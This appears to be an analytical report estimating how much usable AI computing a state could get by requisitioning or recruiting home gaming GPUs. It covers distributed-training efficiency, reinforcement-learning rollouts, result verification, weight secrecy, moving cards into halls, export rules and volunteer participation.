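In Pluralis-8B, the outside participants' groups achieved a little over half the utilisation of the groups that the company ran alone.

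Much of this kind of loss comes from waiting for the network. Ryabinin and colleagues compared real runs with a best case in which the network takes no time. Using 400 T4s, which are small data-centre chips, they reached 92% of the best case on a model that reuses its parameters across layers, but 46% on an ordinary model, which has many more parameters to synchronise. A set of 56 A100s reached only 66% and 32% respectively, because a faster chip finishes its share sooner and needs a faster connection to stay busy. Even the T4s needed 318 megabits per second of upload capacity on the first model, about five times the 60 that Epoch AI takes as typical for a home.

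Lack of memory also slows training. A card that discards its activations and recalculates them does eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a quarter of its arithmetic is repetition (own calculation). Moving part of the model to the computer's main memory can be slower or faster than splitting the layers across machines, depending on how wide the layers are. In Ryabinin and colleagues' tests, it took 273 minutes per batch against 168 for very wide layers, but 34 minutes against 44 for narrower ones.

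A value of 0.9 is plausible for a model that fits on one card and rarely exchanges results, since the RTX 5070 in that setup computes 94% of the time. The central value of 0.6 is for short chains of machines with compressed traffic, and 0.3 is for chains without good compression. All three values include time spent waiting for the connection, so we apply no separate discount for slow internet.

### Cards that are too small or too old

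Excluding old cards would remove almost none of the raw capacity, but excluding cards with little memory would remove more. About 40% of machines in the November Steam survey had at least 12 GB of graphics memory. If 85% of machines have a separate GPU, that is 47% of the machines with one. Cards with at least 12 GB are also faster than average, so they hold 66% to 75% of the raw capacity, assuming averages of 45 teraFLOP/s for cards with 12 GB, 70 for 16 GB and 140 for anything larger. A minimum of 16 GB would leave 40% to 46% (own calculations).

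The central value assumes the work needs cards with at least 12 GB of memory, the low value assumes it needs at least 16 GB, and the high value assumes 8 GB is enough. If a state took only the fastest tenth of cards, the value would be 0.26, which is below this range.

### What additional replicas cost

Training with many replicas produces a slightly worse model from the same amount of computing. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this for DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas. They trained seven models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, tuned the settings separately for each case, and measured the error on text the models had not seen. Most runs used 20 tokens per parameter and 30 inner steps. They also trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, but with at most four replicas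 and settings predicted from the smaller models.

| Parameters | Extra error, 4 replicas | Extra error, 8 replicas | Computing lost, 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.23-fold |
| 180 million | 1.1% | 2.3% | 1.62-fold |
| 550 million | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.42-fold |
| 1.3 billion | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.32-fold |
| 2.4 billion | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.25-fold |
| 4 billion | 0.2% | not tested | |
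| 10 billion | 0.3% | not tested | |

The last column is an own calculation, and it shows why small differences in error matter. In conventional training the error fell in proportion to $N^{-0.0953}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Because the number of tokens grows with $N$, computing grows with $N^2$, and the error falls only as the 0.0477th power of computing. If $L_M$ is the error with $M$ replicas and $L_{\text{conv}}$ the error of conventional training, the computing lost is

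$$k = \left(\frac{L_M}{L_{\text{conv}}}\right)^{1/0.0477} \approx \left(\frac{L_M}{L_{\text{conv}}}\right)^{21}$$

An error 1% higher is thus equivalent to losing a factor of 1.23 in computing.

The loss clearly shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters, but the evidence beyond that is mixed. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models imply that four replicas should match conventional training at about 4 billion parameters and beat it at 10 billion (own calculation). In the actual runs, four replicas were 0.2% worse at 4 billion and 0.3% worse at 10 billion. The settings may have been slightly off, or the improvement may level out. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* is more encouraging, since its eight replicas matched conventional training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. But it compared benchmark scores, which could easily hide a 1%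 difference in error.

### From eight replicas to a million

Epoch AI reads these results as a 1.5-fold loss of computing from one to eight replicas, in the middle of the range in the table. It then assumes that every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5:

$$k(M) = 1.5^{\log_8 M}$$

For 10,000 replicas, $\log_8 M$ is 4.43 and the loss is 6.0-fold, which is Epoch's figure. For a million replicas, $\log_8 M$ is 6.64 and the loss is 14.8-fold (own calculation).

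Epoch itself calls this extrapolation naive. Charles and colleagues tested at most eight replicas, so 10,000 is 1,250 times their maximum and a million is 125,000 times. The result also depends heavily on the choice of formula so far beyond the tested range. Their joint formula for model size and replica count gives losses of 1.6-fold at eight replicas, 9-fold at 10,000 and 26-fold at a million (own calculations). Another formula predicted the error of their 2.4-billion-parameter model better, but it puts the replica count in an exponent and gives absurd results for a million replicas.

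*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tests part of the gap in a later experiment with up to 128 replicas. It compares DiLoCo with its own variant, IsoLoCo, which evens out the averaged update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. At 128 replicas, DiLoCo's error was 16.5% higher than that of conventional training and IsoLoCo's was 9.7% higher. The table converts these results into computing lost (own calculations). The ranges come from using two exponents, the one above and one derived from the paper's conventional runs.

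| Parameters | Replicas | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo | 1.5-fold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 million | 8 | 1.6–1.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 178 million | 64 | 9–11 | 3.6–4.2 | 2.25 |
| 178 million | 128 | 24–36 | 7–9 | 2.6 |
| 512 million | 8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 512 million | 64 | 6–7 | 1.9–2.1 | 2.25 |

The rule works at eight replicas but fails badly for plain DiLoCo at 64. It also applies the same penalty, about 14%, each time the number of replicas doubles, whereas the measured penalty grows. The small model's error rose by 0.055 from 8 to 16 replicas and by 0.160 from 64 to 128.

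IsoLoCo comes close to the rule at 512 million parameters, but the comparison with conventional training overstates its performance. A data centre could also use IsoLoCo with a single replica, which beats conventional training too. Compared with that single-replica version, 64 replicas lose about a factor of three (own calculation).

The rise is steep partly because the replicas share a fixed batch. With 128 replicas, each got about 4,000 tokens per update, or two short texts. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, explain that small shares degrade training because modern methods rescale the gradient before using it. A replica with little data has a noisy gradient, and rescaling many noisy gradients before averaging them gives a different result from averaging first, even after a single step. In tests with 8 to 96 replicas, methods that spread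 the noise evenly across directions reduced degradation by up to 6% relative to existing ones at 96 replicas. The gap to conventional training also narrowed as models and datasets grew.

Better methods won't help if there is too little work to divide among the homes. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows only as the number of replicas to the power of 0.34, so for a million replicas it would be about 110 times the best size for one. Starting from the 2 million tokens that Horoi and colleagues used for their billion-parameter model, each home would get about 220 tokens per update, a tenth of one text (own calculation). A million separate replicas of a small model is therefore a poor use of a million homes, whatever the exact penalty.

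The central values in the first table follow Epoch's rule. The high and low values replace the rule's factor of 1.5 with the losses measured at eight replicas for the models with 2.4 billion and 35 million parameters, respectively. This gives losses of 2.7-fold and 35-fold at 10,000 replicas, and 4.4-fold and about 210-fold at a million. Nobody has tested this many replicas, so the range is not a confidence interval.

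### Grouping homes into one replica

A state could split each replica across several homes. This reduces the number of replicas and allows a larger model, but the homes in a group must pass activations to one another within every update, so each depends on the others staying online. If each home drops out once every eight hours on average, a group of 10 loses a member every 48 minutes and a group of 100 every five minutes.

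How long chips wait for network traffic depends on the width of the model's layers, compression and network delay. In Ryabinin and colleagues' tests over connections of 500 megabits per second, chips working on layers 4,096 numbers wide were busy 32% of the time with no added delay and 10% with a delay of 200 milliseconds. For layers three times as wide, the figures were 82% and 49%. A model with the narrower layers, but with compressed traffic and more layers on each machine, reached 90% and 59%.

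The table shows the trade-off for a million homes with 12 GB cards (own calculations). It assumes Epoch's rule for replicas, and relative utilisation of 0.9 for a card working alone, 0.6 in a group of 10 and 0.4 in a group of 100. The figure for groups of 100 is a guess, because the longest chain in the runs described earlier had 16 machines. The "rigid" results assume that a group has to stop for ten minutes whenever a member leaves, and the "flexible" results assume that it can send work to spare machines and keep 96% of its speed.

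| Homes per replica | Replicas | Largest model | Replica efficiency | Relative utilisation | Capacity left, rigid | Capacity left, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.75 billion | 0.07 | 0.9 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 7.5 billion | 0.11 | 0.6 | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 75 billion | 0.17 | 0.4 | 2.2% | 6.4% |

On these assumptions, grouping gains almost nothing in efficiency. Groups of 10 reduce the replica loss by a factor of 1.57, so they help only if each card keeps at least 64% of the output it would have alone. For groups of 100, the threshold is 41%. The better reason to group homes is to train larger models, because a model with 75 billion parameters can use far more homes than one with 0.75 billion. Larger models also seem to lose less per replica, which the table does not count, and grouping gains more if the true penalty is steeper than Epoch's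 rule. But rigid groups of 100 would lose two-thirds of their time to failures, so groups that large need flexible routing.

### Multiplying the discounts

The discounts multiply because each applies only to the capacity left after the others. If cards with enough memory hold 70% of the raw capacity and are free half the time, 35% remains. Adding the losses of 30% and 50% would give 20%, which is too low because it subtracts the busy hours of cards that were already excluded.

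With 10,000 replicas, multiplying the central values gives 3% of raw capacity, before subtracting owners who don't take part. Using all the low values gives 0.05%, and using all the high values gives 24%. If the errors are independent, a more likely range is 0.4% to 9% (own calculations). Most of the width of that range comes from uncertainty about the replicas.

Multiplying averages is exact only if the factors are unrelated. For speed $F$ and availability $h$,

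$$\overline{F h} = \overline{F}\,\overline{h} + \mathrm{Cov}(F, h)$$

where the bars are averages and the last term is negative if fast cards are free less often. Suppose half the cards run at 60 teraFLOP/s and are free 40% of the time, and the other half run at 16 and are free 60% of the time. The averages multiply to 19 teraFLOP/s per card, but the true figure is 16.8, so the estimate is 13% too high (own calculation). *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (2010) treats the resources of SETI@home machines as correlated for this kind of reason, using measurements from 2006 to 2010.

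Some correlations help the state. Cards with more memory tend to be faster, so the memory discount above is a share of capacity, not of cards. Machines that are on all day drop out less, so a low value for hours probably goes with a low value for drop-outs.

The replica discount depends on the number of machines working at once, so it changes with participation and hours. Under Epoch's rule, doubling the number of homes in a run raises its usable capacity by only 75% (own calculation). An estimate that varies participation but holds efficiency fixed will overstate the benefit of recruiting more owners.

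Double counting usually happens when someone combines a broad measurement with narrower ones. Anderson's 60% already allows for owners using their computers, so a further deduction for gaming hours would count that use twice. The 63% from Pluralis-8B already includes losses from slow connections, interruptions and the lower utilisation of the participants' cards. An estimate that starts from 63% should apply only the discounts for hours and memory, an allowance for less reliable machines, and a deduction for any replicas beyond those in that run.

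## Choosing the work and the place

The discount for training with many replicas, the largest in the last section, applies only when all the machines train one set of parameters. A state could give home devices work that doesn't require this. It could also take the cards from people's homes and run them together in large halls.

### What each job needs from a machine

The table compares five jobs. Its entries are rough and follow from the memory and traffic figures in this section and the previous two.

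| Job | Traffic | Memory | Delay it tolerates | Suitable devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to gigabytes per exchange, both ways | 16 bytes per parameter | Hours between whole replicas, well under a second between split layers | Gaming cards, mostly 12 GB or more |
| Rollouts for reinforcement learning | New weights every few updates, text in return | 2 bytes per parameter at 16 bits, plus working memory | A few training steps, often an hour or two | Gaming cards, Macs with large memory |
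| Synthetic data | The model once, then text | As for rollouts | Days | As for rollouts, plus consoles if their makers allow it |
| Serving finished models | The model once, then text | As for rollouts, or less at lower precision | Seconds | Gaming cards and Macs, phones for very small models |
| Simulation and search | Small files | Often under 1 GB | Days | Almost any device |

Synthetic data here means text that one model generates for training another. Like rollouts and serving, generating it only runs the model forwards, so the machine doesn't store gradients or running averages. A 12 GB card that can train a model of 0.75 billion parameters can therefore generate text with one of nearly 6 billion. Generating text with a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, stored at 8 bits, takes a chain of 28 cards with 24 GB each, compared with 448 for training (own calculations).

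Such a chain would still be slow. If each message between homes takes 20 milliseconds, each token takes over half a second to pass through 28 homes, and a 1,000-token answer takes more than nine minutes (own calculation), longer than most people would wait. The delay hardly matters for rollouts and synthetic data, because the chain can work on many answers at once. Home machines could therefore serve small models to the public, but could run large ones only for work without a deadline.

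Home computers could still help training indirectly by serving users, since each request they handle frees some data-centre time. Roughly half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 went to serving users. The drawbacks are that home computers would run a smaller model and that people's private questions would pass through strangers' computers.

Simulations like Folding@home's suit the widest range of devices. A state might want them for their own sake, for example to look for a drug, but they don't produce a better language model. Ordinary processors do have one use in AI training, which is to run the programs and simulated computers in which a model practises. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cursor trained its trillion-parameter Composer 2 by reinforcement learning across three regions with GPUs and four with ordinary processors. Computers without a gaming card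 could do some of the work that Cursor ran on ordinary processors.

### INTELLECT-2

The best-known attempt to scatter rollouts is a two-week project from 2025 by Prime Intellect, the developer of INTELLECT-1. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, started from QwQ-32B, a finished model with 32 billion parameters, and tried to improve it at mathematics and programming. A trusted cluster did all the training. Outside contributors, with over 800 machines by Epoch AI's count, generated the rollouts. One round went as follows:

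1. The cluster sent the current weights, 62 gigabytes, to the contributors through relay servers. This took 14 minutes on average.
2. The contributors' machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems and scored them.
3. Separate validator machines checked the answers, typically within a minute.
4. The cluster used the accepted answers for eight updates, while the contributors were already working on the next batch.

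In the shorter of the two main runs, a full batch was ready about 22 minutes after the weights arrived, and training also took about 22 minutes. These stages overlapped, so the cluster spent little time waiting. The overlap also meant that the answers came from weights at least two rounds old. In earlier tests with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, delays of up to four rounds did no visible harm.

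The contributors did four to four and a half times as much computing as the cluster, partly because Jaghouar and colleagues discarded every problem on which all 16 answers got the same score. Training relies on differences between better and worse answers, so these problems could not improve the model, and the contributors had to generate more answers until the batch was full. As models take on harder problems, a larger share of answers will probably be discarded, which would increase the amount of work that scattered machines can do.

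The resulting model was only slightly better than the original. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming test, but fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on a test of following instructions. It also didn't learn to keep its answers to a requested length. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so there may have been little left to gain. The run is good evidence that the method works, but only weak evidence of how much it can improve a model.

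It is also weak evidence about using computers in homes, because contributors received the weights at about 590 megabits per second and some had complete H100 servers. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take 83 minutes, or nearly four rounds (own calculation), which is about the longest delay the tests covered. Prime Intellect ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting.

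### Getting new weights to a home

Recent work has removed most of this traffic. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of the 16-bit weights don't change from one update to the next. Each reinforcement learning update moves a weight by a tiny amount, and a 16-bit number of the usual type can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of its value. The cluster keeps the small changes in 32-bit copies until they are large enough together to alter the 16-bit weights. It therefore has to send only the weights that changed, and the receiver ends up with exactly the same model as if it had downloaded everything.

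For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cuts each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. At 100 megabits per second, that takes 11 seconds instead of 19 minutes. Sending the full weights to a million homes every 20 minutes would require 93 terabits per second, while sending only the changes would require less than one (own calculations). A computer switched off for 12 hours would miss 36 transfers, or about 5 gigabytes, which is less than the full model.

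Miahi and Belilovsky used the method in a live run over the public internet. Ruan and colleagues independently found the same pattern, with 1% to 3% of weights changing per step in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Their system sent 79 times less data for an 8-billion-parameter model and came within 9% of the speed of an ideal data centre. But they built it for rented cloud GPUs with connections of 1 to 10 gigabits per second, so the speed result doesn't apply directly to households.

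### How many gaming cards replace an H100

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, made the most useful comparison for a requisition. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model twice, using eight H100s for the training each time. In one run, ten H100s in the same network generated the rollouts. In the other, 76 RTX 5090s generated them over long-distance connections. The model improved about equally in both runs.

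At the rental prices that Song and colleagues give, both totals correspond to about 37 hours, so the 76 cards worked about as fast as the ten H100s. The cards have a raw capacity of 16 H100e, which means that each H100e did 63% as much work as an H100 in the data centre (own calculations). The 0.6 used earlier for relative utilisation therefore seems reasonable for rollouts too.

The gaming cards did worse than their memory speed would suggest. Generating text is limited mainly by how fast a chip can read the weights from its memory, and an RTX 5090 reads about half as fast as an H100, though it has only a fifth of the arithmetic speed. Memory size probably explains the shortfall. The model takes 64 GB at 16 bits, which fits on one H100 but not on a 32 GB card, so several cards probably had to share each copy. Gaming cards may compare more favourably with a smaller model.

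The experiment also tested delay and failure. Weights up to six steps old made little difference to the result, but training could become unstable when the limit was eleven steps. In a smaller test with eight machines and no spares, losing one cut output by an eighth until a replacement was running four minutes later. Song and colleagues don't claim that the system would survive losing half its machines at once. A national system could lose close to that share every evening when people start playing games.

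Rollout machines don't have to merge their parameters, so the discount for replicas doesn't apply. Multiplying the other central values from the last section gives 18% of raw capacity, compared with 3% for pretraining with 10,000 replicas, before subtracting owners who don't take part (own calculation).

Rollouts are also limited by the hardware available to train on them. In the *ECHO-2* comparison, the hardware that generated rollouts was worth 1.25 times the hardware that trained, and in INTELLECT-2 the contributors did up to 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster. At these ratios, China's four largest known sites, with about 312,000 H100e, could use rollouts from 390,000 to 1.4 million H100e. Chinese gaming cards would supply about 450,000 H100e at 18% of their raw capacity (own calculations), so the data centres could probably use most of it. A state without a large data centre would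 gain much less from rollouts, however many gaming cards its citizens owned.

### SYNTHETIC-2

Synthetic data can be generated without a training cluster, and the model does not change during the work. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes a run in which 1,253 GPUs produced four million worked solutions to puzzles, mathematics problems and programming tasks in three days. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of the time, wrote solutions for other models to imitate. Three smaller models also attempted the tasks, so that developers could tell how hard each task was and choose suitable ones for later reinforcement learning.

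The software grouped machines by speed and location and gave each member a few of the model's layers. If one machine failed, the software dissolved its group and gave the work to others. This is simpler than recovering from a failure in pretraining, because only some unfinished answers are lost.

The run attracted ordinary gaming cards, but they contributed little of the computing power. The 92 largest servers held 736 H100s and H200s. Even if the other 517 GPUs had all been RTX 4090s, they would have provided only a tenth of the raw capacity (own calculation). Prime Intellect's published example settings for DeepSeek-R1 require servers with at least 640 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the gaming cards probably ran the smaller models.

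A state could use this kind of work to build up training material before a large run, and could stop and restart the work without harm. The usefulness of that material is harder to judge, because a new model trained to imitate an existing one may not become much more capable than it.

### Catching faulty and hostile results

A home computer can return a wrong answer because it overheats, because its owner runs a smaller model to save electricity, or because someone tampers with the result. Volunteer projects check for errors by giving each task to two machines and comparing the answers, but this works poorly for language models. Different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, and a small difference early in an answer can change every word after it, so two machines may give different answers even when both have run the task correctly.

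INTELLECT-2 and SYNTHETIC-2 used a check that needs less computation, introduced in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). While a machine generates text, it records the 128 largest values in the output of the model's final layers once every 32 tokens, and packs them into 258 bytes. A trusted validator then runs the finished text through the same model and compares the values with the record. Rounding barely changes the largest values, but a different model, a changed instruction or lower precision changes them noticeably. In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, the method detected every change tested and raised no false alarms.

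The check takes little computing because the validator already has the whole text and can process all the tokens in one pass. The machine that wrote the text had to produce one token at a time and read all the weights from memory for each. According to Prime Intellect, checking typically takes one twenty-fifth as much work as generating the text, and it raised 37 false alarms in four million answers. Recording the values slowed the contributors' machines by about 1%.

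At that rate, checking every answer from a fleet that does the work of 100,000 H100e would take 4,000 H100e of trusted hardware, and checking a random tenth would take 400. Random checks are enough to catch persistent cheats, because a machine that falsifies 30 answers has only a 4% chance of escaping when the validator checks one in ten (own calculations).

Some mathematical proofs need no trusted validator, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 18 days to verify the proof.

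TOPLOC confirms that the right model wrote the text, but it doesn't check the reported score. In INTELLECT-2, the contributors' machines calculated the scores, and the only check on scores that Jaghouar and colleagues list is whether they fall within the permitted range. An owner could, in principle, return a genuine answer with a false score. A state could prevent this by scoring the answers itself, which takes little computing for a mathematics problem and more for a long programming task.

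Pretraining is harder to check. A machine that calculates gradients already processes its text in one pass, so a validator that repeats the calculation needs just as much computation. The validator has to rely on small samples, as in Covenant-72B, or on weaker evidence. In Pluralis's run with consumer cards, the software only checked that participants were running the right program, and Snewin acknowledges that participants might send random gradients because they take less computation to produce.

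Compulsion would probably make all of these problems worse. INTELLECT-2 expelled any machine that returned bad results, which deters contributors who want to stay, but a reluctant owner would welcome expulsion. A state would have to pay for accepted work or fine people for rejected work, and a fine requires proof that the owner was at fault rather than the hardware, such as a worn-out fan. Reluctant owners could also act together, for instance by sharing a program that sabotages results in a way that is hard to detect. Every run described here relied on willing participants, so the size of this effect is unknown.

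Some reluctance would be reasonable. In INTELLECT-2, contributors' computers ran programs written by the model in a protected area. Owners ordered to allow this on a computer that holds family photos and bank details would have good reason to worry about how well that protection works.

### Keeping the weights secret

A military model's weights would need to stay secret, unlike those of INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect published. A rival with a copy could use the model without paying for its training, study it for weaknesses, and search at leisure for inputs that make it fail. A card has to hold the weights in its memory to use them, and the computer's owner controls its software and can open its case. Some data-centre chips can encrypt the data they are working on, but gaming cards generally can't.

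Splitting a model's layers among homes protects it from theft less than it seems to. Suppose a state divides a model into 32 parts and gives each home one part at random. A spy would need to control about 130 homes, on average, to collect all 32 parts (own calculation, from the formula 32 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/32)). That is one in 7,700 if a million homes take part. The spy would need even fewer if the software regularly reassigns machines to different parts to replace those that drop out.

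The state can keep some layers on its own machines so that a thief would have only an incomplete model. Pluralis did this with the first and last groups of layers, though for other reasons. But all the traffic would have to pass through the state's data centres twice, and someone with most of the layers might be able to train replacements for the missing ones at a small fraction of the original cost.

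Rollouts are particularly exposed because the cluster repeatedly sends out the improved weights, so a spy could follow the model's progress to the end. Even without the weights, a spy could learn what the model is for from the tasks, such as a set of practice problems about finding submarines.

A state could avoid most of the danger by choosing which work to send to civilian hardware. Home computers could run published models on harmless tasks to produce synthetic data, while data centres handle secret weights and tasks. Scattered hardware would then be useful to a military programme mainly for developing general skills such as mathematics and programming, and for taking over civilian work to free secure chips.

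### Collecting the cards into halls

If the law lets the state take the cards and not only their use, the state could avoid the problems of running them in homes by moving them to a guarded hall. There they would run day and night, share a fast network, and be out of reach of their former owners.

Only desktop cards are suitable, because manufacturers solder laptop GPUs in place. Laptops account for about 40% of the separate GPUs estimated earlier. The table shows what a million desktop cards would provide, with two existing sites for comparison. It assumes that the cards draw 200, 350 and 450 watts, from the top row down, and that the rest of the server adds 100 watts per card (own calculations).

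| Hardware | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million average cards | 38,000 | 300 MW | 127 |
| One million from the fastest tenth | 98,000 | 450 MW | 218 |
| One million RTX 4090s | 165,000 | 550 MW | 300 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,184 |

A million cards from the fastest tenth would therefore have slightly more raw capacity than Horinger and use more than two and a half times as much power. They would fill 125,000 servers with eight cards each. A state short of electricity or data-centre space would do far better to install new AI chips in the same building, if it could get them.

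The servers would also cost $1.5 billion, assuming $12,000 each for the case, processor, memory, power supply and network equipment. The same money would buy 50,000 H100s at $30,000 each, which would have half the hall's raw capacity (own calculation). Collecting cards makes economic sense only for a state that can't buy AI chips at any reasonable price, for example because of a blockade or export controls.

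Finding 450 megawatts and a building that can remove the heat would probably take longer than handling the cards. National parcel services in both countries can deliver a million packages within days. If testing and installing a card takes half an hour and assembling a server takes four hours, 3,000 people could do the million hours of work in six weeks (own calculation). With an existing hall that has power to spare, the whole project might take three to six months. A new building of this size would take about two years, based on the average Epoch uses for its projections.

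The benefit of collecting cards into halls depends on the job. If cards in a hall are available 90% of the time and reach 70% of a data-centre chip's utilisation, a million from the fastest tenth would provide about 62,000 H100e. Left in people's homes, the same cards would provide about 25,000 for rollouts, but only 4,000 for pretraining with 10,000 replicas (own calculations, using the central values for hours, drop-outs and utilisation). Collection therefore multiplies their useful computing power by about 15 for pretraining, but by only two and a half for rollouts. The gain for rollouts is hard to justify when it means building 125,000 servers and taking a million people's cards.

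Putting the cards in one hall doesn't give them more memory or better connections to one another. A server with eight 24 GB cards has 192 GB of memory, enough to train a 12-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter, so a 100-billion-parameter model would need nine servers per replica. Within each server, recent gaming cards exchange data through the main circuit board, because Nvidia reserves its much faster direct links for data-centre chips. The assumed 70% is therefore optimistic for very large models. Cryptocurrency miners ran warehouses full of gaming cards until 2022, which shows that power and cooling are manageable, but mining requires almost no communication between cards.

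### Rebuilt cards and export rules

Chinese workshops have partly solved the memory problem. Since the United States restricted exports of the RTX 4090 in October 2023, they have moved the card's graphics chip to a new circuit board with 48 GB of memory instead of 24, and fitted a slimmer cooler that blows hot air out of the back. With the original cooler, the cards are too thick for eight to fit side by side in a normal server. A rebuilt card can hold a model twice as large, which halves the number of cards per replica and the traffic between them.

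The trade is informal, so its volume and prices are uncertain, and small workshops are a poor guide to the cost of rebuilding a million cards. At an assumed $500 per card for labour, boards and coolers, the work would cost $500 million, excluding new memory. Doubling the memory of a million RTX 4090s would take another 12 million 2 GB chips (own calculations) during a worldwide shortage. A state in a hurry would probably change only the coolers, or leave the cards unmodified and mount them in open frames, as miners did.

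The export rules also affect which cards China could requisition. Since 2023 they have restricted gaming cards that score 4,800 or more, where the score is a chip's dense operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,280 and the RTX 5090 about 6,700, while the RTX 5080 scores 3,600 (own calculations from Nvidia's figures). Nvidia responded with slower versions for China, such as the RTX 5090 D, which has 2,375 advertised TOPS and scores 4,750, just under the limit.

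The rule therefore removed at most the top two models from legal sale. It left the best cards sold legally in China about 30% slower on this measure than the American RTX 5090, though smugglers have brought in some of the restricted ones. The threshold doesn't count memory, so a workshop can add memory to a permitted card without affecting its score. The rule has little effect on the total for a fleet whose capacity comes mostly from mid-range cards, but it matters more for a hall, where the state would want the fastest cards it could find.

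## Estimating how many owners would take part

A state could ask owners to lend their machines, pay them to do so, or order them to. The share of owners who would take part, $s_d$ in the formula for usable capacity, is very hard to estimate because no government has tried any of these approaches with home computers. The closest evidence comes from science projects that asked for help and from a cryptocurrency that paid for it. For compulsion, the best guide is the case of an army that requisitioned horses.

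In this estimate, a card takes part if it does some work in a typical week. Counting only the cards running at a given moment would subtract idle hours twice, because the estimate already includes a reduction for them.

### Volunteers

Folding@home had about 30,000 active devices at the start of 2020. When it began simulating the proteins of the coronavirus, it grew to over a million in less than three months, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021). At the reported peak, about 280,000 GPUs were taking part. That is under 0.1% of the 325 million separate GPUs estimated earlier for 2026 (own calculation). The world's total in 2020 was different, but the share taking part was still very small.

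Conditions were very good for recruiting volunteers. People were stuck at home and frightened, the need was obvious, and the software was free. Zimmerman and colleagues think many joined because they otherwise felt helpless. Most didn't stay, and by October 2025 the project's computing power had fallen to about 1% of its announced peak, roughly its level before the pandemic.

The BOINC projects had about 700,000 active devices in 2019, or 0.035% of the 2 billion computers that Anderson counted. Most people who try volunteer computing eventually give it up. Rosetta@home, a protein project that runs on BOINC, has registered 4.5 million computers since 2005, and about 23,000 of them are active, or one in 200 (own calculations). Some of the inactive computers are old ones that their owners have replaced.

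Making it easier to join attracts many more people but does much less to keep them taking part. From 2007 to 2012, Sony offered Folding@home on the PlayStation 3, where users could join by pressing a few buttons. More than 15 million people used it, about one for every five consoles sold. Together they contributed over 100 million hours, which is less than seven hours each (own calculation). The reported hours may be too low, since they imply that only about 2,000 consoles were running at any moment on average, but even ten times as many hours would be under three days per person.

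A national appeal in an emergency would reach nearly everyone, which Folding@home never did. Anderson estimated that 5% to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, which suggests what such an appeal might achieve at best. But he meant people who hear about a science project, and many of them probably already had some interest in science.

### Folding@home's peak in H100e

Folding@home announced a speed of about 2.4 exaFLOP/s on 13 April 2020, according to Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). Epoch AI uses a more exact figure, 2.43e18 FLOP/s. At 1e15 FLOP/s per H100e, that equals 2,430 H100e, but the conversion is only rough because of how the project calculated its speed.

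The figure includes operations that no GPU performed. A GPU can do some steps of a simulation in fewer operations than an ordinary "x86" processor, so the project converted GPU work into the number of operations an x86 processor would have needed. AnandTech's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020) gives the speed of Windows machines on 25 March as 680 petaFLOP/s before conversion and 1,385 after, so the conversion roughly doubled their total.

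The project also counted too many machines as active, because its website included every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, even if the owner had since switched it off for good. Zimmerman and colleagues counted only the devices that took part within three days and assumed a low speed for each. This gave a peak of 1.01 exaFLOP/s, also after conversion.

| Basis | FLOP/s | H100e |
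|---|---|---|
| Announced peak, April 2020 | 2.43e18 | 2,430 |
| Announced peak without the x86 conversion | 1.2e18 | 1,200 |
| Three-day count | 1.01e18 | 1,010 |
| Three-day count without the x86 conversion | 5.3e17 | 530 |
| The same 280,000 GPUs at the 2026 average of 38 teraFLOP/s | 1.06e19 | 10,600 |

All the H100e figures and the second, fourth and fifth speeds are own calculations. The last row is much higher because of newer cards and a different kind of arithmetic. Folding@home's simulations rely largely on 32-bit numbers and the GPU's ordinary circuits, while H100e measures 16-bit arithmetic on circuits built for AI, which many of the cards from 2020 lacked. An H100 performs about 67 teraFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so matching the 1.2e18 FLOP/s in the second row would take about 18,000 of them (own calculation). Compared with H100s, the network was therefore much more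 powerful for simulating proteins than it would have been for training a language model.

Epoch AI multiplies the announced peak by 100 days and gets about 2e25 FLOP, the size of GPT-4's training run. On the three-day count without the conversion, 100 days would give 4.6e24 FLOP (own calculation), less than a quarter as much, before subtracting losses from training over the internet. The number of cards is therefore a better guide to what volunteers could offer now than the number of exaFLOP/s.

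### Paid owners

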